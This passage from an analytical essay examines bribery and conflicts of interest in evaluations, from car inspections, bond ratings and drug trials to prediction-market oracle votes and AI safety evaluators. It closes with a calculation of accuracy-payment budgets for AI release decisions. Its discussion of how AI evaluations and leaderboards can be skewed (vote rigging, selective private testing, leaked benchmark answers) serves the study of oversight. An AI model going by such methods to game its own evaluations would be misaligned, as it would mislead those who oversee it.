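In the second row, the lenient garage looks stricter because so many owners of bad cars choose it. Researchers can adjust for a car's age, model and mileage, as Bennett and colleagues did, but not for an engine fault that only the owner knows about.

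It is also hard to tell whether customers corrupt honest inspectors or simply find the dishonest ones. Bennett and colleagues found that garages in their first year were particularly lenient when they faced competition. They may have been willing to cheat from the start, or may have cheated because they had few regular customers. Either way, honest garages could lose business without anyone offering them a bribe.

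The two explanations call for different remedies. If customers find inspectors who are already lenient, assigning inspectors at random would leave them with much less to gain from leniency, and might cost less than paying every inspector enough to make up for lost business. Random assignment would be less effective against a briber who could approach whichever inspector was assigned.

### Bond ratings before and after issuers paid

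Bond ratings avoid part of this problem because two agencies often rate the same bond. Moody's began charging bond issuers in 1970, while Standard & Poor's (S&P) charged investors until July 1974. *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same corporate bonds issued between 1971 and 1978.

When only Moody's charged bond issuers, its ratings were higher than S&P's. After S&P started charging them too, its ratings rose until the difference disappeared. S&P raised its ratings only for bonds that were likely to bring it larger fees or that had lower credit quality, so the change doesn't look like a general move towards higher ratings.

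The average increase was about a fifth of a rating category. In a summary of the study, Jiang and colleagues estimate that this lowered the interest rate by about 0.1 percentage points and saved the issuer $51,000 a year in 1974 dollars. An issuer could pay a lenient agency up to $51,000 a year more than a strict one without losing money. This figure measures the issuer's stake in the rating rather than the size of a bribe, since an agency can gain from a favorable rating by charging its ordinary fee and keeping the client.

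S&P might have been too strict before 1974, so higher ratings afterward were not necessarily less accurate. *Is There a Relationship Benefit in Credit Ratings?* (Mählmann, 2011) provides more direct evidence of inflated ratings. Companies with longer relationships with an agency had better ratings than otherwise similar companies, but they did not default less often. Investors seem to have noticed, because they paid less for these companies' bonds than the ratings would suggest. However, some companies may have learned what information to show the agency, which would improve their ratings even if the agency was trying to be accurate.

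Making investors pay for ratings does not remove the problem if investors also want high ratings. Some investors have to hold more capital against bonds with low ratings, so a high rating lets them buy a riskier, more profitable bond without setting aside the extra capital. *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings* (Fazeli, 2020) found that Egan-Jones, an agency paid by investors, tended to upgrade bonds that offered higher yields.

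Adding another rating agency may not help. Bennett and colleagues cite Becker and Milbourn, who found that ratings rose when a third agency entered the market. More evaluators can provide more independent opinions, but if a developer can choose among them, it also has more chances to find a lenient one.

### Drug and device studies

In medicine, the company that makes a product often pays for the study that tests it. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), a review by the medical evidence reviewer Cochrane, combined 75 papers on the effects of such funding. Manufacturer-sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as others to report favorable results on whether the product worked, and 1.34 times as likely to reach favorable conclusions. If 60% of other studies had favorable results, for example, about 76% of sponsored ones would.

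Sponsored studies did at least as well as others on the usual measures of quality. For instance, they were no more likely to have problems with how they assigned patients to treatments, and they did better at keeping participants and researchers from knowing who received which treatment. But their conclusions were less likely to agree with their own results. A reviewer who checked only for the standard flaws would have missed much of the difference, just as someone checking an AI evaluation might miss an unusually small token budget.

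Cochrane rates the evidence on results as moderate in quality and the evidence on conclusions as low. Sponsored and independent studies can also differ for reasons other than bias. For example, a company may fund only trials of products that already look promising.

Nejstgaard, Clayton and colleagues reduce this problem in *Association Between Commercial Funding and Estimated Intervention Effects in Randomized Trials* by comparing trials within the same meta-analysis, which combines trials of similar treatments. Preliminary results from about a fifth of the 4,936 trials in their database suggest that commercially funded trials exaggerate benefits by about 10%, measured by odds ratios. If other trials found that a drug cut the odds of a heart attack by 20%, commercially funded ones would find a cut of about 28%.

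In these studies the company pays for the research itself, and none of them detects a bribe. Researchers may favor the sponsor because they hope for more work or share its optimism. The company may also have chosen the question and analyzed the data itself. Paying the researchers for accuracy would not correct a bias the company had built into the trial's design.

### A token vote that settled a bet

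People who never hired an inspector can also gain from a false report if they have bet on what it will say. Polymarket is a website where users trade contracts on real-world events. Anyone can propose an answer about whether an event happened by posting a bond, typically $750, and anyone else can challenge it with an equal bond. Holders of a digital token called UMA then vote on the challenged answer with tokens they have deposited, and their vote determines which bettors get paid.

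In March 2025, Polymarket had a contract on whether Ukraine would agree to a mineral deal with the United States before April, with about $7 million in trading. *The Oracle Is Not Enough* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes how someone proposed "yes" before any qualifying agreement existed. Another user challenged the answer, but the voters accepted it. The market's probability of "yes" jumped from 9% to 100% between March 24 and 25, according to *Polymarket, UMA Communities Lock Horns After $7M Ukraine Bet Resolves*. A bettor who bought $5,400 of "yes" contracts at 9% would have made a profit of about $55,000.

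The largest winner made roughly that much too, according to *Polymarket Suffers UMA Governance Attack After Rouge Actor Becomes Top-5 Token Staker*, while the largest loser lost around $73,000. One of the accounts that voted "yes" held about 1.3 million tokens, which would have cost over $2 million to buy. Polymarket admitted that the result went against its own clarification of the rules but refused to refund anyone.

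The vote itself put very little of that $2 million at risk. According to the documentation for UMA's voting system, *DVM 2.0*, voters would initially lose 0.1% of their deposit for each wrong or missed vote. If that rate still applied in 2025, voting for the losing answer would have cost the account about $2,000, less than 4% of the largest winner's profit.

Even this small penalty depended on what the other voters did. OpenZeppelin (2022), a company that checks the security of such software, explains that minority and absent voters pay the penalties to the majority. If a false answer wins, the voters who backed it therefore lose none of their deposits and collect money from those who voted for the truth. The P + epsilon attack exploits this weakness of majority scoring.

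A fall in the token's price was a greater risk. If the vote had lowered UMA's price by 3%, the account would have lost about $60,000, more than the largest winner made. That risk may deter a voter who owns many tokens from lying for a small profit, but it does much less to deter someone with few tokens from taking a bribe.

None of this proves that the account's owner had placed a bet or taken a bribe. The owner had started buying tokens more than a year earlier, and UMA's supporters denied that the vote was an attack. The account also may not have decided the vote. It was one of the five largest depositors, but an answer needs 65% of the votes to win, according to Liu and colleagues. Other voters may have supported "yes" because they expected it to win.

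Liu and colleagues examined 3,029 disputed Polymarket contracts to see how often cheating could be profitable. In 24 of them, the possible gain from a false answer was larger than the value of the tokens needed to control the vote. The other contracts were not necessarily safe, because a winning majority keeps its tokens.

Their solution is to let a trusted reviewer check disputed votes afterwards and confiscate the deposits of those who backed a false answer. The deposits must then total at least

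required deposits = possible gain ÷ share of the vote needed to win

If the possible gain is $1 million and the threshold is 65%, voters must deposit about $1.54 million in total, so anyone who controls 65% of the deposits has at least $1 million to lose. Honest voters keep their deposits, so the scheme costs much less than the amount at risk. Liu and colleagues estimate that a total reward of about $480 would attract enough voters for 99% of the contracts the system could secure, even if checking the facts cost each voter an average of $4.

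These calculations assume that someone always reports a false result and that the reviewer always judges it correctly, so a briber would have reason to approach the reviewer instead. Some questions also have no clear answer. For example, Polymarket users have argued over whether clothes worn by Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, counted as a suit. Confiscating deposits in such a case would punish people for an honest disagreement.

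### People who can bet on their own findings

A betting market can also give a report's author a reason to change it, even if nobody offers a bribe. In October 2024, Polymarket users traded $44 million in contracts on who an HBO documentary would identify as Satoshi Nakamoto, the unknown inventor of Bitcoin. The film-makers' choice would settle the bets. Rahman, Al-Chami and Clark (2025), in *SoK*, found no obvious sign of insider trading and report that the director said he had not bet and had advised his team not to.

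Before the film came out, people circulated false evidence about whom it would name, including forged closing credits and a supposed email from an HBO executive. The fakes barely affected prices. But someone who worked on the film could have profited without fooling other traders, either by betting on the name they knew was coming or by betting on an unlikely name and trying to get it into the film.

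An AI evaluator whose unpublished findings would settle a bet would be in the same position. The evaluator could bet on the result, which would create a conflict of interest, or sell it to another bettor, which would be bribery if the buyer paid for a particular finding. Evaluation organizations would need to ban staff from betting on their own reports, and an accuracy payment would have to outweigh whatever someone could win by changing a report.

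## How AI evaluators are paid and where reports have been questioned

No public record documents an outright bribe of an AI safety evaluator. The disputes of 2025 and 2026 concern conflicts of interest, such as donors who work for the companies under test, evaluators who discuss jobs with those companies, and rivals who own shares in an evaluator. Secret payments could exist, but AI evaluators publish too few reports to detect them with the kind of statistical analysis that found bribes at Mexico City's smog checks.

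### Donations, free tokens and fees

METR relies mainly on donations. Its supporters include the Audacious Project (a funding initiative housed at TED), the Pew and Packard foundations, Schmidt Sciences, people from the trading firm Jane Street, and the UK AI Security Institute. It also has a small contract with the European AI Office. METR reports that it has never accepted funding from AI companies, and it refuses donations from employees of frontier developers. It also takes no compensation for its evaluations, according to METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control*.

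METR accepts what it calls "significant free tokens" from developers, which it uses for evaluations, research and engineering. Tokens would make a poor bribe because nobody can spend them on personal purchases. But an evaluator that plans its research around free tokens would have to find more money or run fewer tests if a developer withdrew them.

Refusing fees is also expensive. Elizabeth Barnes, METR's founder, says that METR has to compete with frontier laboratories for staff. Donors have to cover their salaries, and Tech Policy Press describes philanthropic support for outside assessments as unpredictable and insufficient.

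Transluce, a nonprofit that investigates how AI models behave, received 32% of its 2025 revenue from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees and 6% from those of OpenAI employees, according to its *Independence and Transparency Policy*. These donations were all unrestricted, and the companies themselves gave nothing. As of November 2026 Transluce had done no paid evaluations, though its policy allows them if it discloses the payment.

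These donors cannot dictate a finding, because Transluce refuses money that gives a funder editorial control. They may still have a large stake in what it finds. If Anthropic employees' gifts moved in proportion to their company's value, a 10% fall in that value would reduce Transluce's revenue by about 3%. The money could also bias Transluce against OpenAI, which it agreed in November 2026 to assess. Employees of Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, gave Transluce more than five times as much as OpenAI employees did.

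Transluce's percentages cover only donors who worked for a developer at the time of the gift, so someone who had left Anthropic with a large shareholding would not count towards the 32%. The policy is otherwise fairly strict. Transluce holds no shares in AI developers, and it bars staff from evaluating a developer if they, a spouse or a dependent have a significant financial interest in it.

The UK AI Security Institute is part of a government department, so taxpayers fund it and no developer can cut its budget. But the government still has reasons to stay on good terms with developers. It wants them to invest in Britain, and it signed cooperation agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2025.

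Apollo Research began in 2023 with philanthropic grants and now also offers a monitoring product called Watcher. If it sold Watcher to a developer whose models it was testing, it could lose a customer by writing a critical report. SecureBio lets some companies cover its costs, and OpenAI has a standing offer to pay its outside assessors. Both arrangements are closer to ordinary fees.

### Donors with shares in AI companies

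METR's ban on donations from developers' employees does not cover foundations whose founders have invested in AI. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) maps the connections among 12 evaluation organizations, the charities that fund them and the AI companies. It describes a pattern in which billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities, the charities fund evaluators, and staff move among the companies, charities and evaluators.

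Epoch AI, a research group that runs AI benchmarks, has a donor of this kind. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists about $26 million in 2026 from Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker formerly called Open Philanthropy. Coefficient Giving's main funders are Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a founder of Facebook who was an early investor in Anthropic.

Bak-Coleman asks how people would react if oil companies' shareholders funded the groups that judged oil companies. The comparison is fair with respect to public trust, but it is less clear which way the funding would bias a report on AI. A donor with Anthropic shares gains from a reassuring report about Anthropic. But many of the same donors support evaluators because they fear that AI could cause a catastrophe, and an evaluator hoping to please them might exaggerate the danger. These two pressures may not cancel out, and a reader can't tell from a list of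 grants which is stronger.

Bak-Coleman also expects defenders to reply that some investors have moved their shares into charitable vehicles. That removes most of the personal profit, but the charity still has more to give away if the company does well.

None of this is bribery, because nobody has shown that a donor offered money for a particular finding. An accuracy payment would also be an awkward remedy, because it would go to whoever wrote the report, while the donor influences the whole organization's budget for years.

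### Evaluators inside OpenAI and Anthropic

In late 2026 the largest developers began bringing outside evaluators into their offices. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors on November 16. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) had announced a month earlier that METR staff were receiving access like that of employees. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture.

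Transluce published the terms of its six-week pilot with OpenAI in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides equipment and desks. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends and decides on requests for further access. OpenAI also sees the report before publication and can ask Transluce to remove non-public information. Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, but the full report goes to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

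Apollo Research has a team of six people inside OpenAI for four months, according to *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports, from Apollo's announcement, that OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information but not findings that are merely unfavorable. Apollo can publish what OpenAI employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal.

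These powers let a developer change what the public learns without paying anyone. The clearest example is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which estimates how much faster Anthropic is improving its models. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions protected information that could help other developers move faster. That may well be true, but outsiders cannot check it or judge whether METR interpreted the missing evidence correctly.

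METR assigned the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff to its assessment of Anthropic for eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic supplied free tokens but did not pay METR. An accuracy payment for this assessment would have been hard to design because the main estimate was very uncertain. METR thought Anthropic was improving its models at about twice the earlier rate, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

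METR has published unwelcome conclusions about Anthropic despite depending on it for access. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and judged that the section on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion. It published that review in May 2026, before its staff began working inside Anthropic in August. In a review of Anthropic's August report, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low but thought Anthropic's models might already have crossed an early warning threshold. The reviews are good evidence that METR is willing to disagree with Anthropic in public, but they don't show whether it would have been harsher if it had not hoped for further access.

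Accenture's position is more awkward because it and Anthropic announced a joint business group in December 2025 to help large companies adopt Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Anthropic says independent evaluators shouldn't hold its shares or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture is big enough to survive without this business, but the appeal of the services it sells depends partly on customers trusting Claude.

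Developers still choose their own assessors in both programs. *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) proposes to change this.

### What the AEF-1 standard requires

According to Transluce's *Governance*, the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of evaluation organizations that Transluce founded and chairs, published AEF-1, its standard for independent evaluations, in December 2025. Evaluators can publish the standard's checklist with their reports to disclose the conditions they worked under. METR staff also contributed to the standard (METR, 2025). Its writers therefore have experience with evaluations, but the standard also applies to their own work.

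Several clauses deal with money. The wording is available in Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, which criticizes the standard, and in Transluce's policy:

| Clause | What it requires | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 2.2 | The developer under test has no organizational or financial control over the evaluator | Control by one of the developer's rivals |
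| 2.3 | The evaluator publishes and follows a conflict-of-interest policy | How strict the policy is on points the standard does not settle |
| 2.4 | The evaluator clearly discloses potential conflicts of interest | Whether the evaluator recognizes a conflict and reports it |
| 2.4(3) | The evaluator discloses relevant shareholdings, including a competitor's stake in the evaluator | Whether a disclosed stake should rule the evaluator out |
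| 2.4(5) | The evaluator states whether staff on the evaluation also work for the developer or its direct competitors | Recent jobs, past consulting and job offers |

Most of these clauses rely on disclosure, which lets readers decide how much to discount a report but does very little against a secret bribe.

The Forum went further in a September 2026 open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*, which calls for evaluators that developers do not own or govern and that have no other significant business with them. Accenture would probably fail the requirement on other business. The letter also calls for evaluators to refuse any payment or reward that depends on their findings. This condition is not limited to payments from the developer, so it also covers a bribe from a rival or a customer.

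Like the Illinois Act's ban on pay that depends on results, this condition could rule out accuracy payments unless the Forum made an exception.

The letter also calls for funding that continues after an unflattering report, and for protection against retaliatory lawsuits. These measures would help honest evaluators who fear losing money, but they would not stop others from taking bribes.

### Job talks during an evaluation

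Bak-Coleman's most convincing criticism is that the AEF-1 checklist covers employment by the developer only during the evaluation. An evaluator who left the company last month or has an offer to join it next month can truthfully report no such employment. Scientific journals usually ask about a longer period. *PNAS*, for example, treats interests from the previous 48 months as relevant.

Bak-Coleman reports, for example, that one of the evaluators in METR's assessment of Anthropic was in talks with Anthropic about a job, while the checklist recorded "No" for simultaneous employment. METR evidently did not conceal the talks, since Bak-Coleman's source is the disclosure section of METR's own report. Clause 2.4 also requires evaluators to disclose potential conflicts in general, which seems to include a possible job. The checklist is more at fault than METR, because a less careful evaluator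 could follow every specific prompt and never mention such talks.

Even after disclosure, the evaluator has a reason to please Anthropic. Suppose a job there would pay $300,000 a year more than the evaluator's current one, and the evaluator would expect to stay for three years. If a favorable report raised the chance of an offer by one percentage point, it would be worth $9,000 to the evaluator in expectation. With a payment weight of $1 million, moving a reported probability from 0.90 to 0.95 costs the evaluator only $1,250 in expected accuracy payments. The payer would need a weight of $7.2 million to offset that gain for this lie, so taking the evaluator off the project would be far cheaper.

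The job offer would have been a bribe if Anthropic had made it in return for a better report, but nobody has alleged that. Anthropic would also have had little reason to bribe anyone for METR's conclusion, which was that the models had plausibly crossed a warning threshold.

Bak-Coleman gives two more examples that the employment question misses. A researcher who had consulted for OpenAI on the risks of AI persuasion later co-wrote a Transluce report that evaluated OpenAI's GPT-4o. Another left OpenAI for METR and then worked on a METR report that covered OpenAI. Evaluators with such experience know where to look for problems, and banning them all would shrink an already small field. A reader would still want to know whether a former employee kept any shares. OpenAI's protocols for its embedded assessments include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, which partly address this gap.

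The checklist's specific questions also don't cover shares held by relatives. In Bak-Coleman's invented example, a founder gives his shares to his sister, leaves the company and starts an organization that evaluates it. The general duty to disclose conflicts should probably still require him to disclose his sister's shares.

### Goodfire and its two possible patrons

Clause 2.2 bars financial control by the developer under test but not by its rivals. Bak-Coleman gives the example of Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and OpenAI named Goodfire as one of its embedded assessors in November 2026.

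If Anthropic still owns its shares in Goodfire, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose them but would not disqualify it. Bak-Coleman acknowledges that the public announcements don't reveal whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. Goodfire's staff do not gain directly from harm to OpenAI, as they might if Goodfire owned shares in Anthropic. The investment would bias the assessment only if Anthropic pressured Goodfire or Goodfire hoped for something more from Anthropic.

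OpenAI may have had more influence over Goodfire than Anthropic did. Mowshowitz cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Since it refused, Goodfire was presumably not desperate to please OpenAI, but its owners might still want to keep a future sale possible.

The assessment also differs from a public safety audit. OpenAI says the findings are mainly for its own researchers, who will use them to improve safety, though Goodfire will publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work. If so, a biased report would mostly mislead OpenAI, which has good reason to want the truth about its training runs. The conflict of interest would be far more serious if a regulator or insurer relied on Goodfire's findings.

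### The value of being invited back

Bak-Coleman also argues that AEF-1 cannot deal with future access. An evaluator who expects a critical report to end the relationship has a reason to soften the report, even without a payment or a threat.

METR's evaluations show how much access matters. METR lists 15 evaluation reports from March 2023 to September 2026, and it produced 12 of them in partnership with the developer. The other three covered models that anyone can download, from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen. METR occasionally tests other models after their release without the developer's help, but it then goes without early access and internal records.

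Transluce faces this incentive in its OpenAI pilot. The two organizations intend to follow the six-week pilot with a more complete assessment with broader access in early 2027, but they have not settled the details. Transluce will therefore write its first report while it still needs OpenAI's agreement for the second. It has promised to publish what access it requested and what OpenAI refused, which would make some kinds of retaliation visible.

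An accuracy payment could offset this pressure only if the value of access could be measured in money. For a nonprofit whose purpose is to study frontier models, losing access to one of the few companies that build them might be worse than losing any plausible bonus. Access that the developer could not withdraw after an unfavorable report would remove the problem more directly.

People involved with the Forum contacted Bak-Coleman after the first post and cited AEF-1 as evidence of their safeguards. Bak-Coleman responded in the second post, published on December 3, 2026. AEF-1's general disclosure clause is a reasonable safeguard for job offers and family shareholdings, but it doesn't help with future access, because almost every evaluator wants access and disclosing that would change nothing.

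### OpenAI and the FrontierMath benchmark

The best-known dispute over a developer funding an evaluation concerned a test of mathematical ability rather than safety. Epoch AI launched FrontierMath, a set of very hard original mathematics problems, in November 2024. On December 20, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of the problems, compared with about 2% for earlier models. Epoch AI disclosed the same day that OpenAI had supported the benchmark.

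Some of the mathematicians who wrote problems had not known about OpenAI's role. In January 2025, Epoch AI's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, admitted that the group should have been more open, and said its contract had prevented it from disclosing the partnership until around the time o3 was announced. OpenAI had access to most of the problems and solutions but had agreed verbally not to train on them. Epoch AI was preparing a set of about 50 problems whose solutions it would withhold.

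In April 2025, Epoch AI tested the released version of OpenAI's o3 and measured a score of about 10%, compared with the 25% OpenAI had reported. The gap does not prove that OpenAI cheated, because the released model was different from the one OpenAI had tested in December, OpenAI had probably used more computing power, and the two tests covered different sets of problems. But OpenAI had paid for the test, held most of the answers and announced its own score, so outsiders had little reason to take the 25% on trust.

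OpenAI paid for the creation of the FrontierMath problems, and there is no evidence that it paid for a particular score. A secrecy clause turned an otherwise ordinary contract into a scandal. OpenAI also had access to the solutions, which raised the problem of a leaked test, and accuracy payments cannot fix that. Epoch AI now describes OpenAI's ownership and access on its FrontierMath pages, and its list of donors includes a $70,000 grant from Coefficient Giving for the benchmark in March 2025.

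### Moving a model up a leaderboard

Public leaderboards are open to cheaper forms of influence. The best known, Chatbot Arena, shows users two anonymous answers to the same question and ranks models by which answers people prefer. It measures popularity more than safety, but customers and investors follow it, and its votes are useful to researchers because anyone can count them.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that a few large developers could test many private versions of a model and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 before it released Llama 4. If all 27 were equally good and each score had a typical random error of 10 points, the best would appear about 20 points better than it was, on average, through luck alone, even if nobody misreported a vote.

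Singh and colleagues also estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of the site's voting data. Developers can use this data to tune their models to users' tastes. The leaderboard's operators disputed parts of the analysis. They defended private testing, saying that the policy was published, was open to every developer and helped people find out which models they prefer.

Other researchers studied fake votes. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (Huang, Nasr and colleagues, 2025) estimated from simulations that roughly a thousand votes could noticeably change a model's position. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) estimated that the most efficient method would take hundreds. If accounts and labor cost a dollar a vote, a thousand votes would cost $1,000, a trivial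 sum beside a large developer's marketing budget. Defenses against automated voting would raise the price, and Huang and colleagues worked with the site's operators to strengthen them.

The voters earn nothing for accuracy, so a manipulator has no lost earnings to replace. The cheap Manifold trades have the same weakness, although a trader who pushes a price the wrong way risks losing the stake. The operators could not easily add accuracy payments, because a preference between two answers has no correct outcome to score it against.

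The company that runs the leaderboard began selling evaluations in September 2025, and its customers include AI developers. This gives it a conflict of interest of its own, much like that of a bond rating agency that charges the issuers it rates. Selling evaluations is different from taking payment for a higher rank, and nobody has documented such a payment.

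## Calculation: the budget for one AI release decision, and who could supply it

Suppose a developer would gain $1 billion from the full release of a new model, and a regulator uses reports from 20 evaluators to decide how widely to release it. Theorem 5 then requires a payment budget of $960 million, or $9.6 billion if the regulator reacts only to differences among high probabilities. If evaluators put up deposits and lose part of them for inaccurate forecasts, the average cost in the $960 million case falls to about $8 million. But someone has to supply $160 million in capital, and the scheme still fails if the developer pays cash for a particular report.

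### A release that grows with the reports

In this example, full release counts as 1. The worst possible reports still lead to a release of 0.2, perhaps to a group of vetted customers who bring in a fifth of the developer's gain. Each evaluator reports the probability of a year without a serious incident, and the release rises in a straight line with the average report:

release = 0.2 + 0.8 × average report

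The minimum of 0.2 is there because no finite budget satisfies Theorem 5 without one.

The briber's stake v is what the developer gains from a full release compared with none, and its value of $1 billion is an assumption. For scale, the US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill on the oversight of advanced AI, would place its strictest duties on developers that have earned more than $5 billion in revenue over three years and spent at least $10 billion on AI. A company just above the revenue threshold earns about $1.7 billion a year, so $1 billion is about seven months of its revenue. The stake should include only the extra profit from the new model, which suggests a lower figure. But the largest developers earn far more, and for them $1 billion could be too low.

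To calculate the budget for other cases, let R be the difference between the largest and smallest release, w the width of the range of reports that affect the release, and m the number of evaluators. One evaluator can move the release by R/m in total. Within the range that matters, the slope is R/(w·m). The differentiable sensitivity that Wüthrich and colleagues define is then

∇ = m × (R/m) × R/(w·m) = R²/(w·m)

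and the condition in Theorem 5 becomes

β = 6vR²/(w·m·min f)

Here R is 0.8 and min f is 0.2. If every report from 0 to 1 affects the release, w is 1 and the budget is $19.2 billion divided by the number of evaluators. If only reports between 0.90 and 1.00 matter, w is 0.1 and the budget is ten times larger:

| Number of evaluators | All reports from 0 to 1 matter | Only reports from 0.90 to 1.00 matter |
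|---|---|---|
| 1 | $19.2 billion | $192 billion |
| 5 | $3.84 billion | $38.4 billion |
| 20 | $960 million | $9.6 billion |
| 100 | $192 million | $1.92 billion |

The right-hand column is closer to what a safety regulator would want. A model with an even chance of causing a serious incident would get 60% of a full release under the cheaper rule, but the minimum of 20% under the rule that reacts only between 0.90 and 1.00.

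These budgets are sufficient, but smaller ones would also work. When the release rises evenly across all reports, adaptive payments need only half the amount in the table, as in the flood example. When only reports from 0.90 to 1.00 matter, the saving is about 9%, because adaptive payments already concentrate most of their incentive in that range.

### How the regulator combines the reports

The right-hand column assumes the regulator adjusts each report before averaging, treating anything below 0.90 as 0.90. Suppose it instead averages the original reports and ignores only differences between averages below 0.90. An evaluator can then affect the release with a report of 0.30 or even 0, as long as the other reports are high enough. The payer has to protect the whole range of reports at the steeper slope, which raises the budget for 20 evaluators from $9.6 billion to $96 billion.

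The cheaper method reduces the influence of an evaluator who finds something alarming. Suppose 19 evaluators report 0.99 and one reports 0.20. If the regulator averages the original reports, the release is 60% of full deployment. If it first raises the low report to 0.90, the release is 88%. That evaluator may have found a danger the others missed, so a regulator using the cheaper method would need another way to respond to a serious warning, such as ordering more tests.

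The minimum release affects the budget even more. If the regulator always allowed at least half of a full release, and all reports mattered, the budget for 20 evaluators would fall from $960 million to $150 million. With a minimum of 5%, it would rise to $5.4 billion. The regulator can therefore save most of the money with a minimum of half, but it would then have to allow at least half of a full release for every dangerous model, which testing is meant to prevent.

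The budget is proportional to the developer's stake. If there are 20 evaluators and every report matters, a $100 million stake requires a budget of $96 million, and a $10 billion stake requires $9.6 billion. The scheme is more plausible for a minor product than for a flagship model, where a false report could do the most harm.

### Comparing the budget with the evaluation field

Even the cheaper budgets far exceed what evaluators have now. Epoch AI's largest donor gave it about $26 million in 2026, so $960 million equals about 37 years of such donations. METR's assessment of Anthropic took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks. If each staff member cost $500,000 a year including overheads, which is a guess, the labor cost about $260,000. Paying that amount to each of 20 evaluators would cost about $5.3 million.

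Finding 20 qualified evaluators would also be difficult. *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework* (Freedman and Hadfield, 2026) names METR, Apollo Research and SecureBio, along with leading cybersecurity and audit firms, as organizations that already have much of the relevant expertise. Bak-Coleman's map of the field covers only 12 evaluation organizations, and they don't all study the same risks. A team that tests knowledge of biological weapons may know little about cyberattacks. Five qualified evaluators per risk is therefore more realistic than 20, and the budget would then be $3.84 billion or $38.4 billion.

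A payer could instead collect forecasts from 100 individual experts, but many of them would work in the same organizations. Twenty colleagues who share test results and a manager are not 20 independent evaluators, because a developer might be able to influence all of them by bribing the manager or the person who runs the tests.

### What a cash bribe would cost

Theorem 5 covers a developer that promises evaluators a share of the gain from the whole release. Suppose 20 evaluators each believe the probability of a quiet year is 0.90, all reports matter, and the payment budget is $960 million. If the evaluators report honestly, their average of 0.90 leads to a release of 92%. The developer would have to promise them shares worth $800 million in total to make 1.00 each evaluator's best report, and would gain an extra 8% of release, worth $80 million.

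The developer could get the same result much more cheaply by bribing the evaluators with cash. The $960 million budget gives each evaluator a payment weight of $16 million, so an evaluator who reports 1.00 instead of 0.90 loses an average of $80,000 in accuracy payments. The developer could compensate all 20 for about $1.6 million and keep over $78 million. The accuracy payments would not deter this bribe, so prosecution, exposure and conscience would have to.

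The guarantee does not cover a rival's bribe either, because the release in this example can reach 100%.

### Why the payment budget is not the expected bill

The payment budget β is a cap on total payments, and payments under the adaptive-payment formula are always below it. With a $960 million budget, if 20 evaluators all honestly report 0.95 and all reports matter, total payments average $464 million. The maximum is $480 million, half the cap, which is paid if everyone reports 1.00 and the year is quiet.

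That is still an enormous bill, and most of it is a fixed amount that does not discourage lying. If the payer removes the fixed amount, some payments become negative, which means the evaluator owes money. A deposit ensures that the evaluator can pay.

Suppose each evaluator puts down a deposit and forfeits part of it according to how far the forecast was from what happened:

- b(1 − r)²/2 after a quiet year
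- b·r²/2 after a serious incident

As before, r is the reported chance of a quiet year and b is the payment weight, here $16 million. An evaluator who reports 0.95 loses $20,000 if the year is quiet and $7.22 million if there is an incident. If the evaluator also believes 0.95, the average loss is $380,000. Reporting 1.00 instead raises that average by $20,000, the same amount this lie would cost under the accuracy payments.

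The deposits replace nearly all of the payments. The largest possible loss is $8 million, for an evaluator who reports certainty and is wrong, so 20 evaluators need deposits totaling $160 million. To persuade honest evaluators to take part, the payer has to add their average loss to the ordinary fee, which costs $7.6 million in total. The table compares the two arrangements for 20 evaluators who all believe 0.95:

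| | All reports matter | Only reports from 0.90 to 1.00 matter |
|---|---|---|
| Payment budget required by Theorem 5 | $960 million | $9.6 billion |
| Average bill under the adaptive-payment formula | $464 million | $3.9 billion |
| Total deposits, if evaluators put them up instead | $160 million | $2.3 billion |
| Average loss that the payer has to cover | $7.6 million | $94 million |

Wüthrich and colleagues require payments that never fall below zero, but this variation on their scheme allows losses. If evaluators can afford those losses, it keeps the same differences in payment between reports, which the argument against bribery relies on.

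With deposits, an evaluator's average loss is largest when the evidence is ambiguous. If the chance of an incident is 50%, the average loss is $2 million, so an evaluator who received $380,000 to cover losses would be $1.62 million short on average. Honesty would still be the evaluator's best choice after testing, but evaluators would prefer to work on models that looked safe from the start. The payer could offer more for difficult cases, as long as it fixed the amount before seeing the reports.

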